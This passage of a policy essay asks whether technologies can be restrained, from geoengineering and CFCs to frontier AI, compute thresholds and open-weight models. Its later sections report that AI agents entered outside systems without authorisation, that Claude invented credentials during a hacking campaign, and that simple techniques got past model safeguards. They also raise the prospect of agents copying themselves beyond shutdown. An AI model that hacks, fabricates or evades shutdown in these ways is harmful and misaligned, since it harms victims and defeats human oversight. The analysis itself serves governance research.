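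*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) gives a guess that public opposition raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and by 10 to 30 for SPICE. The lead scientist of SPICE blamed its cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison's numbers are very rough, since he spent only a few hours on each case and had himself taken part in protests against AI. But the SCoPEx flight would have released nothing, so it is hard to explain its cancellation by any physical danger.

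Opposition to geoengineering partly sustains itself, because one of the main objections is that nobody has shown it to be safe, and opponents block the small experiments that might show whether it is.

A few people went ahead anyway, as the futility argument predicts. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, each carrying less than 10 grams of sulphur, and Mexico announced a ban the following January. An independent researcher in Britain secretly ran his own launches with equipment worth less than $1,000. According to Harrison, a commercial flight emits about 100 grams of sulphur a minute, so these launches were far too small to affect the climate.

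Only large countries could matter, and their restraint may not last. Korzekwa isn't surprised that no government has used geoengineering yet, because global warming is not yet very costly and the particles would take effect within months or years. A government can wait until it is desperate. But that doesn't explain why governments have funded so little research, which they would want to finish before an emergency.

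### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

To test a vaccine, researchers usually give it to thousands of people, give a placebo to thousands more, and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so they need fewer people and less time. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, according to Korzekwa, so the method was never forbidden.

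In the United States, committees called institutional review boards decide whether medical research is ethical. Congress created the system in 1974 after a series of scandals. At the Willowbrook school in New York, for example, researchers had deliberately given hepatitis to mentally disabled children. AI Impacts (2023), in its case study of challenge trials, argues that the boards have an incentive to be overcautious. A board that approves a harmful study may become infamous, but if a study leads to an important discovery, the researchers get the credit. Researchers also can't appeal a refusal.

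During the covid pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in challenge trials. The first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. In *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, Rosenheck (2022) notes that the virus was new and deadly, so the risks to volunteers were not low, although the benefits could have been immense.

AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have made vaccines available two months earlier, because they would have taken two months instead of the four that ordinary final-stage trials took. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so ending it two months sooner would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. A second AI Impacts method, which compares deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, gives only 20,000 lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical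 Challenge Trials* cites a separate study's estimate that challenge trials could have saved one to eight months.

The two-month estimate depends on researchers being ready to infect volunteers by July 2020. AI Impacts itself says that preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months, because researchers must produce the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. The shortest time it considers possible is eight months. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so an eight-month preparation would have ended in September and a two-month trial in November, the same month Pfizer and Moderna announced their results. AI Impacts also says that skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to people with covid could save six months, but calls this very speculative. Factories might not have been able to produce the vaccine so soon, and the public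 might not have trusted it.

### Who could have collected the money?

Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technology. The benefits to society were huge, but a company or government responds mostly to the part it can keep. The table compares AI Impacts' estimates of the benefits to society with its estimates of that part.

| Technology | Benefit to society | Who might have gained, and how much |
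|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Up to $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year, plus less climate damage | Power companies and their customers would share the $16 billion |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | A large country, about $10 billion a year |
| Covid challenge trials | $0.8–1.8 trillion in the United States | Pfizer or Moderna, possibly billions of dollars |

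Power companies earn nothing from preventing lung disease among their customers. An oil company might protect its business by paying for geoengineering, but AI Impacts thinks the gain would be marginal and a public backlash could cancel it out. The case study says either vaccine maker could probably have earned billions more by launching two months earlier. Korzekwa isn't sure, because demand was not changing quickly and the companies might have sold about as many doses later.

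Korzekwa therefore can't say whether the profit at stake in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Even $10 billion is a lot of money, so the cases show that disapproval and regulation can outweigh a large profit. They are weaker evidence about a technology whose developers expect to keep most of the gains, and he expects AI to be easier to profit from than nuclear power or geoengineering.

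### Cloning and editing people

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the genetic engineering of humans as another plausible case, though the group has not investigated it. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries, including Britain in 2001, soon banned human cloning. The United States has no federal ban, but some states have their own. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably possible. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a person but never produced evidence, and nobody else has shown that a cloned child exists.

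Sceptics can reply that there was little temptation to clone people. The Mechanize essay, by Barnett and colleagues, claims only that governments cannot hold back technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. A cloned scientist or soldier would take twenty years to grow up and might not have the original's talent. Most couples who can't conceive would rather have a child related to both of them, and ordinary fertility treatment often makes that possible. Some demand surely exists, since people pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone their dogs, but no country would fall behind its rivals by doing without human cloning.

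Editing the genes of embryos has more obvious uses, such as preventing inherited disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules already forbade this, and other scientists condemned him almost immediately. A third edited child had been born by December 2019, when a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

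The rules did not stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies, but in the following years no other scientist publicly claimed to have done the same. The risk fell on three children, so one violation did not defeat the purpose of the rules. Genetic screening of embryos also lets most couples avoid passing on a serious disease without editing, which makes the ban easier to accept.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

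Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out, and worldwide production was supposed to end by 2010. Annual emissions of CFC-11, one of the most common, fell from about 350,000 tonnes in the late 1980s to 54,000 in 2002–2012, and much of what remained was leaking from old foam.

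Then someone started making CFC-11 again. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that its concentration in the air fell at a steady rate until 2012, then only half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also began to contain extra amounts of other industrial gases carried by wind from eastern Asia.

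Montzka and colleagues calculated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), or 25%. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of this. Demolishing old buildings also releases CFC-11, but that would explain the increase only if old stocks had begun to leak implausibly fast. New, unreported production was the most likely cause.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with weather data to work out where the polluted air had come from. The researchers explain the method for general readers at Dialogue Earth. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted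 for at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. There are too few stations elsewhere to say where the rest came from.

China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase the penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs much of the monitoring, described this as a return to the level before 2012. Emissions from eastern China also fell, to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the protocol and quoted Montzka as saying that the protocol appeared to have passed a major test.

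The treaty passed, though slowly. Factories broke the rules for about five years before scientists published the evidence, and they made more CFC-11 than has been emitted so far. Up to 112,000 tonnes of it may still be trapped in foam in eastern China and will leak out over decades. Even so, the extra emissions in 2014–2016 averaged about 4% of the world's annual emissions in the late 1980s. The harm from CFCs is cumulative, so the protocol could achieve nearly all of its purpose while some factories cheated.

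### Where restraint has weakened

Nuclear power has regained some political support. In May 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and Belgium repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power. Companies that run data centres for AI want large amounts of steady electricity and can pay for it. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island once its owner restarts it. According to a JPMorgan report cited in *The axis of US decline*, from the pro-nuclear newsletter Faster, Please!, this demand is improving the economic case for small reactors.

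Critics think safety will suffer. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* claims that the revival "almost exclusively" serves AI, and that officials are using a supposed race with China to discard safety limits that survived the Cold War. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) also warns against using generative AI to help license reactors. The claim that the revival almost exclusively serves AI is too sweeping for the world as a whole, since China and India were each already building ten or more reactors in 2023. In the United States, though, the change fits Korzekwa's doubt fairly well. Restraint lasted for decades while the benefits of nuclear power were spread thinly across the public, and it began to weaken once a few rich companies wanted the electricity for themselves.

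Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company developing reflective particles for geoengineering, raised $60 million from investors in 2025 and hopes to sell its technology to governments. That year a British government agency committed about £57 million to geoengineering research, including outdoor experiments. But Tennessee and Florida have turned the informal restraint into law by banning geoengineering within their borders.

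The American start-up Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Preventive says it won't try to produce a child unless it can show that the method is safe. It cannot currently run a clinical trial legally in the United States, because since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications that involve edited embryos.

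## Why did some restraints hold and others fail?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, explain this mixed record by arguing that restraint lasts only where people lose little by it. They think physics and economic incentives largely determine which technologies humanity develops, and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

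Barnett and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett's group thinks AI follows this pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If inventions arrive soon after what they require becomes available, stopping one inventor achieves very little.

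Barnett and colleagues also argue that isolated societies converge on similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europeans for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, a standing army and tax collectors. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that societies eventually find it.

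On this view, bans hold when people have a substitute for the technology or when its advantages are slow to arrive. Coal and gas were substitutes for nuclear power, and human cloning might take many decades to benefit a country that allowed it. AI would meet neither condition. A machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused to use AI would quickly fall behind.

Mechanize sells automation, so it gains if engineers and legislators come to believe that resistance is pointless. The argument could still be right.

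### Drago's reply

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) compares this view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to act on behalf of individual users. He wants talented engineers to build that kind of system instead.

Drago argues that the wheel, one of the inventions Barnett and colleagues say isolated societies arrived at independently, is a poor example. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians blame the lack of animals to pull them, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Barnett and colleagues' argument also risks being circular. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, notes that if we count only societies with monuments and bureaucracies as civilisations, we will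 find that all civilisations developed them. Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America, had no writing.

His example of renewable energy weakens the thesis more. Solar and wind power couldn't compete with coal for decades, but governments subsidised them until they could. Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a substitute as a given that decides whether restraint is possible. If governments can create substitutes, they have some control over which technologies they can do without.

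Drago's main objection is that the thesis can't be proved wrong. It began as a claim about technology in general and was later narrowed to technologies that give a decisive advantage. If a society holds back a technology for a century, a defender can always say that the technology can't have been decisive. We would then be judging a technology's importance by whether anyone built it, which would make the thesis true by definition.

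This criticism of how Barnett and colleagues use history is fair, but their claim about AI can be tested. They say in advance that AI offers quick and overwhelming advantages, so if governments held it back for fifty years, their claim would be wrong. However, we need to decide before then, and the historical cases can't settle the question if people classify them after seeing how they turned out.

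### What survives of the thesis

Simultaneous invention is good evidence only that one inventor or company cannot prevent a technology by abstaining, because others are usually close behind. Nobody was trying to stop Bell or Hall, so we can't tell from their success what would have happened if a law had bound everyone in the field, or if the necessary equipment had come from a few suppliers.

The list of simultaneous discoveries also leaves out inventions that came late. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before someone invented the flying shuttle in 1733. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s. The workshops of his time could probably have made the parts, but engineers did not build most of it until 1991.

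Even a determinist can think the timing of a technology matters. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that technology largely shapes society, but observes that water can stay frozen in a glacier for a million years before it runs downhill. The United States, Canada and India were all going to leave the British Empire eventually, but how each of them left made an enormous difference to the people living there. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, which is most of what supporters of AI regulation are asking for.

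Not every feasible technology arrives roughly on schedule, but restraint is very hard when rivals could gain a quick, large and irreplaceable advantage from a technology. This pattern fits the five permanent members of the Security Council well, since all of them have kept their nuclear weapons. It doesn't explain every failure, though. Prohibition collapsed because so many people wanted to drink, even though alcohol gave nobody a decisive advantage.

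### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases in which a technology was delayed, restrained or abandoned. The list includes his subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how closely the case resembles AI. He said that many of the cases still needed much more investigation.

He summarised the project in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Some cases were accidents. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Others were deliberate decisions. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. A Soviet committee cancelled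 OGAS, an early design for something like the internet.

Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but machines that nobody built are barely recorded, if at all. People who do come across such a case tend to assume that the machine would never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

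But often the machine wasn't worth building. Maas says that electric cars, which in the 1900s sold as well as petrol cars in the United States, lost ground because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel finds this very implausible. He points out that the energy a battery can store for its weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so the weakness of earlier batteries is a much more obvious explanation. The two explanations overlap, since electric cars seemed less masculine partly because of their short range. But the short range is enough to explain why drivers chose petrol. Teller's bomb is also a doubtful example of restraint, because it is hard to think of a target that would have required it.

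Maas accepts that governments dropped some of these projects because they looked unworkable or too expensive, but he argues that in a few cases they were worried about risks, treaties or public opinion. One way to find these cases is to look at what happened when the restraint ended. Finland's plans for landmines after it left the treaty show that the ban had kept its army from something it wanted, but Prohibition was probably preventing little by the time it ended.

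### Why the cases give no success rate

None of these collections can show what share of attempts at restraint succeed, because their creators chose cases by how they ended. AI Impacts brainstormed, asked others and searched related writing for technologies that people had resisted. Barnett and colleagues mostly picked bans that had failed.

Suppose governments had tried to restrain 1,000 technologies and succeeded with 200. A researcher looking for successes could list 160 of them, and a sceptic could easily list ten failures. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would show that the success rate was 20%. Calculating that rate would require a list of all the attempts, whatever their outcome.

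Such a list would be hard to compile because people forget failed restraints as well as successful ones. Hardly anyone remembers that members of the US Congress introduced bills to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder, now that both machines have fallen out of common use. Some famous successes may not be real, either. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg warns that there is little evidence for the comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing that writers often cite as lasting three centuries.

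The list of attempts is most nearly complete for nuclear weapons, because historians have looked for every country that tried to build them. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that governments started or considered. Nine states have the bomb today, so if each programme belonged to a different country, governments gave up about 70–75% of them. But none of the five permanent members of the Security Council gave theirs up, so even here the success rate depends on which countries one counts.

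Hand-picked cases are still useful, because a comparison of successes with failures can suggest what made the difference.

### Comparing the cases

Sandberg compares a wide range of bans and finds that none have been "watertight." He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places, when the incentives are strong, or when many regulators and developers are involved.

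Bans also affect research and business more than they affect use. Governments have failed to stop people from taking illegal drugs, but scientific research on those drugs fell drastically, because researchers usually work in the open and need funding and a good reputation. A 2006 American law barred banks from processing online gambling payments, though it did not ban the gambling itself. People could get round the law, but it prevented a large American market from developing.

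The table rates the main historical cases on similar factors. The ratings are rough judgements, and "substitutes" means other ways to get most of the same benefit.

| Case | Private gain | Substitutes | Capable actors | Visibility of inputs | Does the adopter bear the harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in the US | High for sellers | Few | Millions | Low | Largely | Limited fall in drinking, then repeal |
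| Music piracy | Small for each user | Few until streaming | Millions | Low | No | Lawsuits failed |
| Short-term rentals in New York | Moderate | Hotels, long leases | Thousands | High, through booking companies | Little | Listings fell by over 80% |
| Bitcoin mining in China | High | Mining abroad | Thousands | Moderate | Little | Much moved abroad, some continued |
| Banned books | Moderate | Safer books | Many printers | Moderate | Little | Scarce where rulers enforced bans |
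| British textile machinery | High | Older machines | Few at first | Moderate | No | Delays of uncertain length |
| Encryption | Moderate | Foreign products | Anyone with a computer | Very low | No | Several years' delay for ordinary users |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high for security | A powerful ally | Dozens of states | High | Partly, through retaliation | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Other weapons | Many states | Low | Partly | Most abstained, the Soviet Union cheated |
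| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas | Dozens of states | Very high | Partly | Stopped or stalled in several countries |
| Solar geoengineering | Low so far | Slower ones | Large states | High at full scale | Partly | No large-scale use |
| Covid challenge trials | Possibly billions of dollars | Slower trials | A few companies | High | No, volunteers do | None before vaccine approval |
| Embryo editing | Low so far | Embryo screening | Many laboratories | Low | No, the child does | Three known children |
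| CFCs | Low | Other chemicals | Many factories | Low, but emissions detectable | Little | Almost ended, with some cheating |
| Frontier AI (provisional) | Very high | Weaker or narrower AI | Few, probably rising | High for training, low for inference | Disputed | Undecided |

No single factor decides whether a restraint holds. Embryo editing is fairly easy to hide, but few parents need it. Nuclear weapons are extremely valuable, yet most countries that could build them have not, because the plants are hard to hide and many of these countries have a nuclear-armed ally. As Barnett and colleagues argue, restraint held mostly where people had some kind of substitute. But the encryption controls failed even though a substitute existed, because it was the same technology from a foreign supplier.

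### Where AI fits

Private gain is a strong reason to expect that AI will be hard to restrain. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI creates stronger incentives than any weapon states have agreed to control, because it is valuable to both armies and businesses. Maas adds that countries found it easier to abandon projects that would take many years and earn nothing along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next.

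Whether a substitute is good enough depends on who wants the technology. Most people and businesses could get many of its benefits from existing models or from specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. Drago thinks such tools could compete with full automation for a long time, but Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to win because a tool is only as fast as the person using it. A government that wants military superiority would probably not accept a weaker model unless its rivals had to do the same.

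The small number of capable actors favours restraint for now. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) notes that few researchers can advance the frontier and that a handful of factories make almost all the best AI chips. But he cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 100 chips in about four years at the slower rate, or in about 14 months at the faster rate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that arms control becomes harder to sustain when more actors have access to a technology and when one defection gives others a reason to follow.

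Rules on AI training are more likely to hold than rules on inference because training is easier to detect. According to Peter Barnett, training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Inference takes only a few. Model weights are also easy to hide, since those of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

It is unclear whether those who adopt AI would bear the harm it causes. Grace argues that an AI system that would probably destroy its makers is worthless to them, so they have no economic reason to build it. That would be a powerful reason for restraint, but only if the makers believed it. She accepts that they might be wrong about the danger, or care more about a chance of scientific success than about later harm. Less extreme harms, such as fraud or lost jobs, would fall mainly on other people.

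Of the cases in the table, nuclear weapons are the most like frontier AI, because both offer very large gains, can be built by only a few actors and require conspicuous facilities. But a state can give up nuclear weapons after building them, as South Africa did, and inspectors can check its stock of uranium. Peter Barnett thinks it could be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy of a trained model is gone. If he is right, governments that want to keep a dangerous model out of use would have to prevent its training.

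## Who would ignore AI laws, and what could they do?

To keep a dangerous model from existing, a government would have to stop everyone who could train it. Far fewer people could train it than could misuse the finished model, because training takes tens of thousands of chips and running it takes a few.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much compute developers used to train particular models. The table converts some of these estimates into chips, assuming training lasts 100 days and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100. The score is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests.

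| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 | 148 |

Catching up with the leading AI models takes much less compute than building them first, if Epoch AI's compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5, which it calls speculative, are roughly right. Moonshot, a Chinese company, almost matched GPT-5 within six months, using about a tenth of the compute. That amount is about 6% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

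If chips rent for $2 an hour each, Moonshot's training run would have cost about $8 million, not counting staff and earlier experiments. A drug cartel could afford that. But it would also need researchers who know how to train a large model, and it has no reason to hire them as long as Moonshot gives its model away.

### From fraudsters to governments

Individuals and criminal groups can run and modify models that other people have trained. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Running the models is also cheap. AISI tested several on a simulated attack on a company's network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost about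 $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

The largest open models are too big for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, so most criminals would have to rent a server from a company that keeps records of its customers. They could instead use an older, smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the most advanced models within a year.

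A small company in a permissive country could take an open model, remove its safeguards and sell access to people other providers have banned. It could also train modest models on rented chips. But it needs a developer to publish the weights, a data centre to run them and a bank or card company to collect the money. Some of these suppliers will probably be in countries with stricter laws, and those countries could require them to check their customers, as New York did with booking companies.

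Large developers would need the least help to break AI laws, because they already have the chips and the staff. They are the only private organisations that can advance the frontier of AI, but they are also the easiest to find and punish. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses over 100 megawatts of electricity, and the company has executives, investors and a bank account. A large developer is therefore more likely to hide a violation than to defy the law openly. Peter Barnett warns that a company could train a dangerous model without officials knowing it exists, so he wants companies to report what their models can do and the law to protect employees who reveal violations. An order to delete a model would be hard to enforce, because developers normally save many copies of the weights during training and a company could get a copy out of its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider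 could.

States have the most freedom to ignore rules, but only the United States and China currently have large frontier developers. Either government could put chips in military sites that it closes to inspectors, or stockpile them before a ban took effect. It would still need researchers, and Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. But the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that other countries can suspect a secret programme without being able to prove it exists. Most other states, like criminals, could run a published or stolen model but would struggle to train a frontier model themselves.

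### Why lawbreakers use lawful companies

Even hackers working for a state with its own AI industry have used an American company's model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, although Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

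Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 because the hackers were using its service. Over ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them, warned the victims and passed information to the authorities. None of this required the hackers to obey any law. A government could require every provider to watch for such misuse and check who its customers are.

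The monitoring did not prevent the first intrusions, and the hackers could have opened new accounts or switched to another model. Nobody outside Anthropic has published the underlying records, and the company benefits if people believe its model is powerful and its monitoring works. But there is little reason to doubt that misuse of commercial models is common. Malpedia, a malware library run by Germany's Fraunhofer Society, links 37 tracked groups to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

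LaFollette's argument that rules on lawful gun sales also affect criminals therefore applies to AI too, as long as the best models are available only through companies that have to obey the law.

### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

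In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai had published a model, GLM-5.3, that was also good at building such attacks. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But in government tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, the safeguards on another model, Kimi K3, also did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox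 for roughly $1,000 each.

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI applied this method to tests of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). Raschka (2026) applied it to an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The table includes earlier estimates by AISI and Epoch AI.

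| Date of estimate | Ability tested | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months | AISI |
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | About 3 months | Raschka |

The estimates use different tests, so they don't show a clear trend. They also count from the day a closed model was released to the public. Companies often have a model for some time before they release it, so open models may be further behind the leading companies' unreleased models.

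A model can also be much further behind in some abilities than a single overall figure suggests. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when Moonshot published it. But when UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

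If these estimates are roughly right, a law that binds only closed developers keeps a new hacking ability from the general public for about half a year. Defenders found thousands of weaknesses in that time, but it is too short to repair every old computer in a hospital. The delay is also more useful against hacking than against biological viruses. Hackers with last year's model may achieve little once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. But a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus could still do so ten years later.

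The lag also depends partly on the leaders, because developers of open models may train them on the outputs of closed models, a technique called distillation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. It adds that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies protect their models better and Chinese developers lose access to rented chips. Raschka's December figure doesn't yet show a growing lag, but the newest models may have finished training before the restrictions took effect.

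Companies decide whether to publish their models' weights. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 deliberately and announced the date in advance. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would therefore apply to a few well-known developers, not to the millions of people who might download them. The main difficulty is that the strongest open models are Chinese, so only the Chinese government could easily enforce the rule on their developers. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026, so a ban in the United States alone would hardly affect what criminals could get.

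Governments have mostly chosen not to restrict the publication of open models. The Washington Examiner reported in early 2024 that the European Union had decided to exempt most open-source models from its AI Act, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. There are good reasons for leniency. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company, and safety researchers can examine its weights. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the Next Web article, replies that a hospital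 cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Stealing a model's weights could have the same effect as publishing them. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop stolen weights from spreading further if only a few people had them, but it would be extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Thieves will not obey rules that keep dangerous models private, so those rules also need to make developers protect the models from theft.

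### AI agents acting without authorisation

In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer entered outside computer systems without permission while the companies were testing them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI having to decide on it. This kind of non-compliance is unusual because an agent has no money to lose and cannot go to prison, so a law cannot deter it in the way Becker described.

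The legal duties fall on the developer instead, and a company running its own tests is about the easiest offender to identify. It can decide how much access an agent has, watch what the agent does and switch it off. Punishing the company may still be difficult, because criminal laws against hacking usually require intent and a developer can truthfully say it never meant its agent to break in. Victims may find it easier to sue for negligence, or under the AI Agent Accountability Act if Congress passes it.

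An agent that runs on an open-weight model is harder to deal with. The company that trained the model cannot switch off someone else's copy, so responsibility falls mainly on the person running it, whom the police may be unable to find. Barnett also considers future agents that could obtain computing power and copy themselves to new servers without human help. Shutting down a dangerous one might be impossible even if everyone agreed to try. He cites a RAND study of extreme measures, such as trying to shut down the global internet, and thinks even these might fail.

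## Can control of AI chips stop those who will not comply?

Developers who ignore AI laws still need chips to train a model, and nobody can make advanced chips in a secret workshop. Governments could therefore restrain these developers by controlling what they can buy. The United States has tried this with China since 2022, and the results are the best evidence on whether it works.

### Why so few companies can make AI chips

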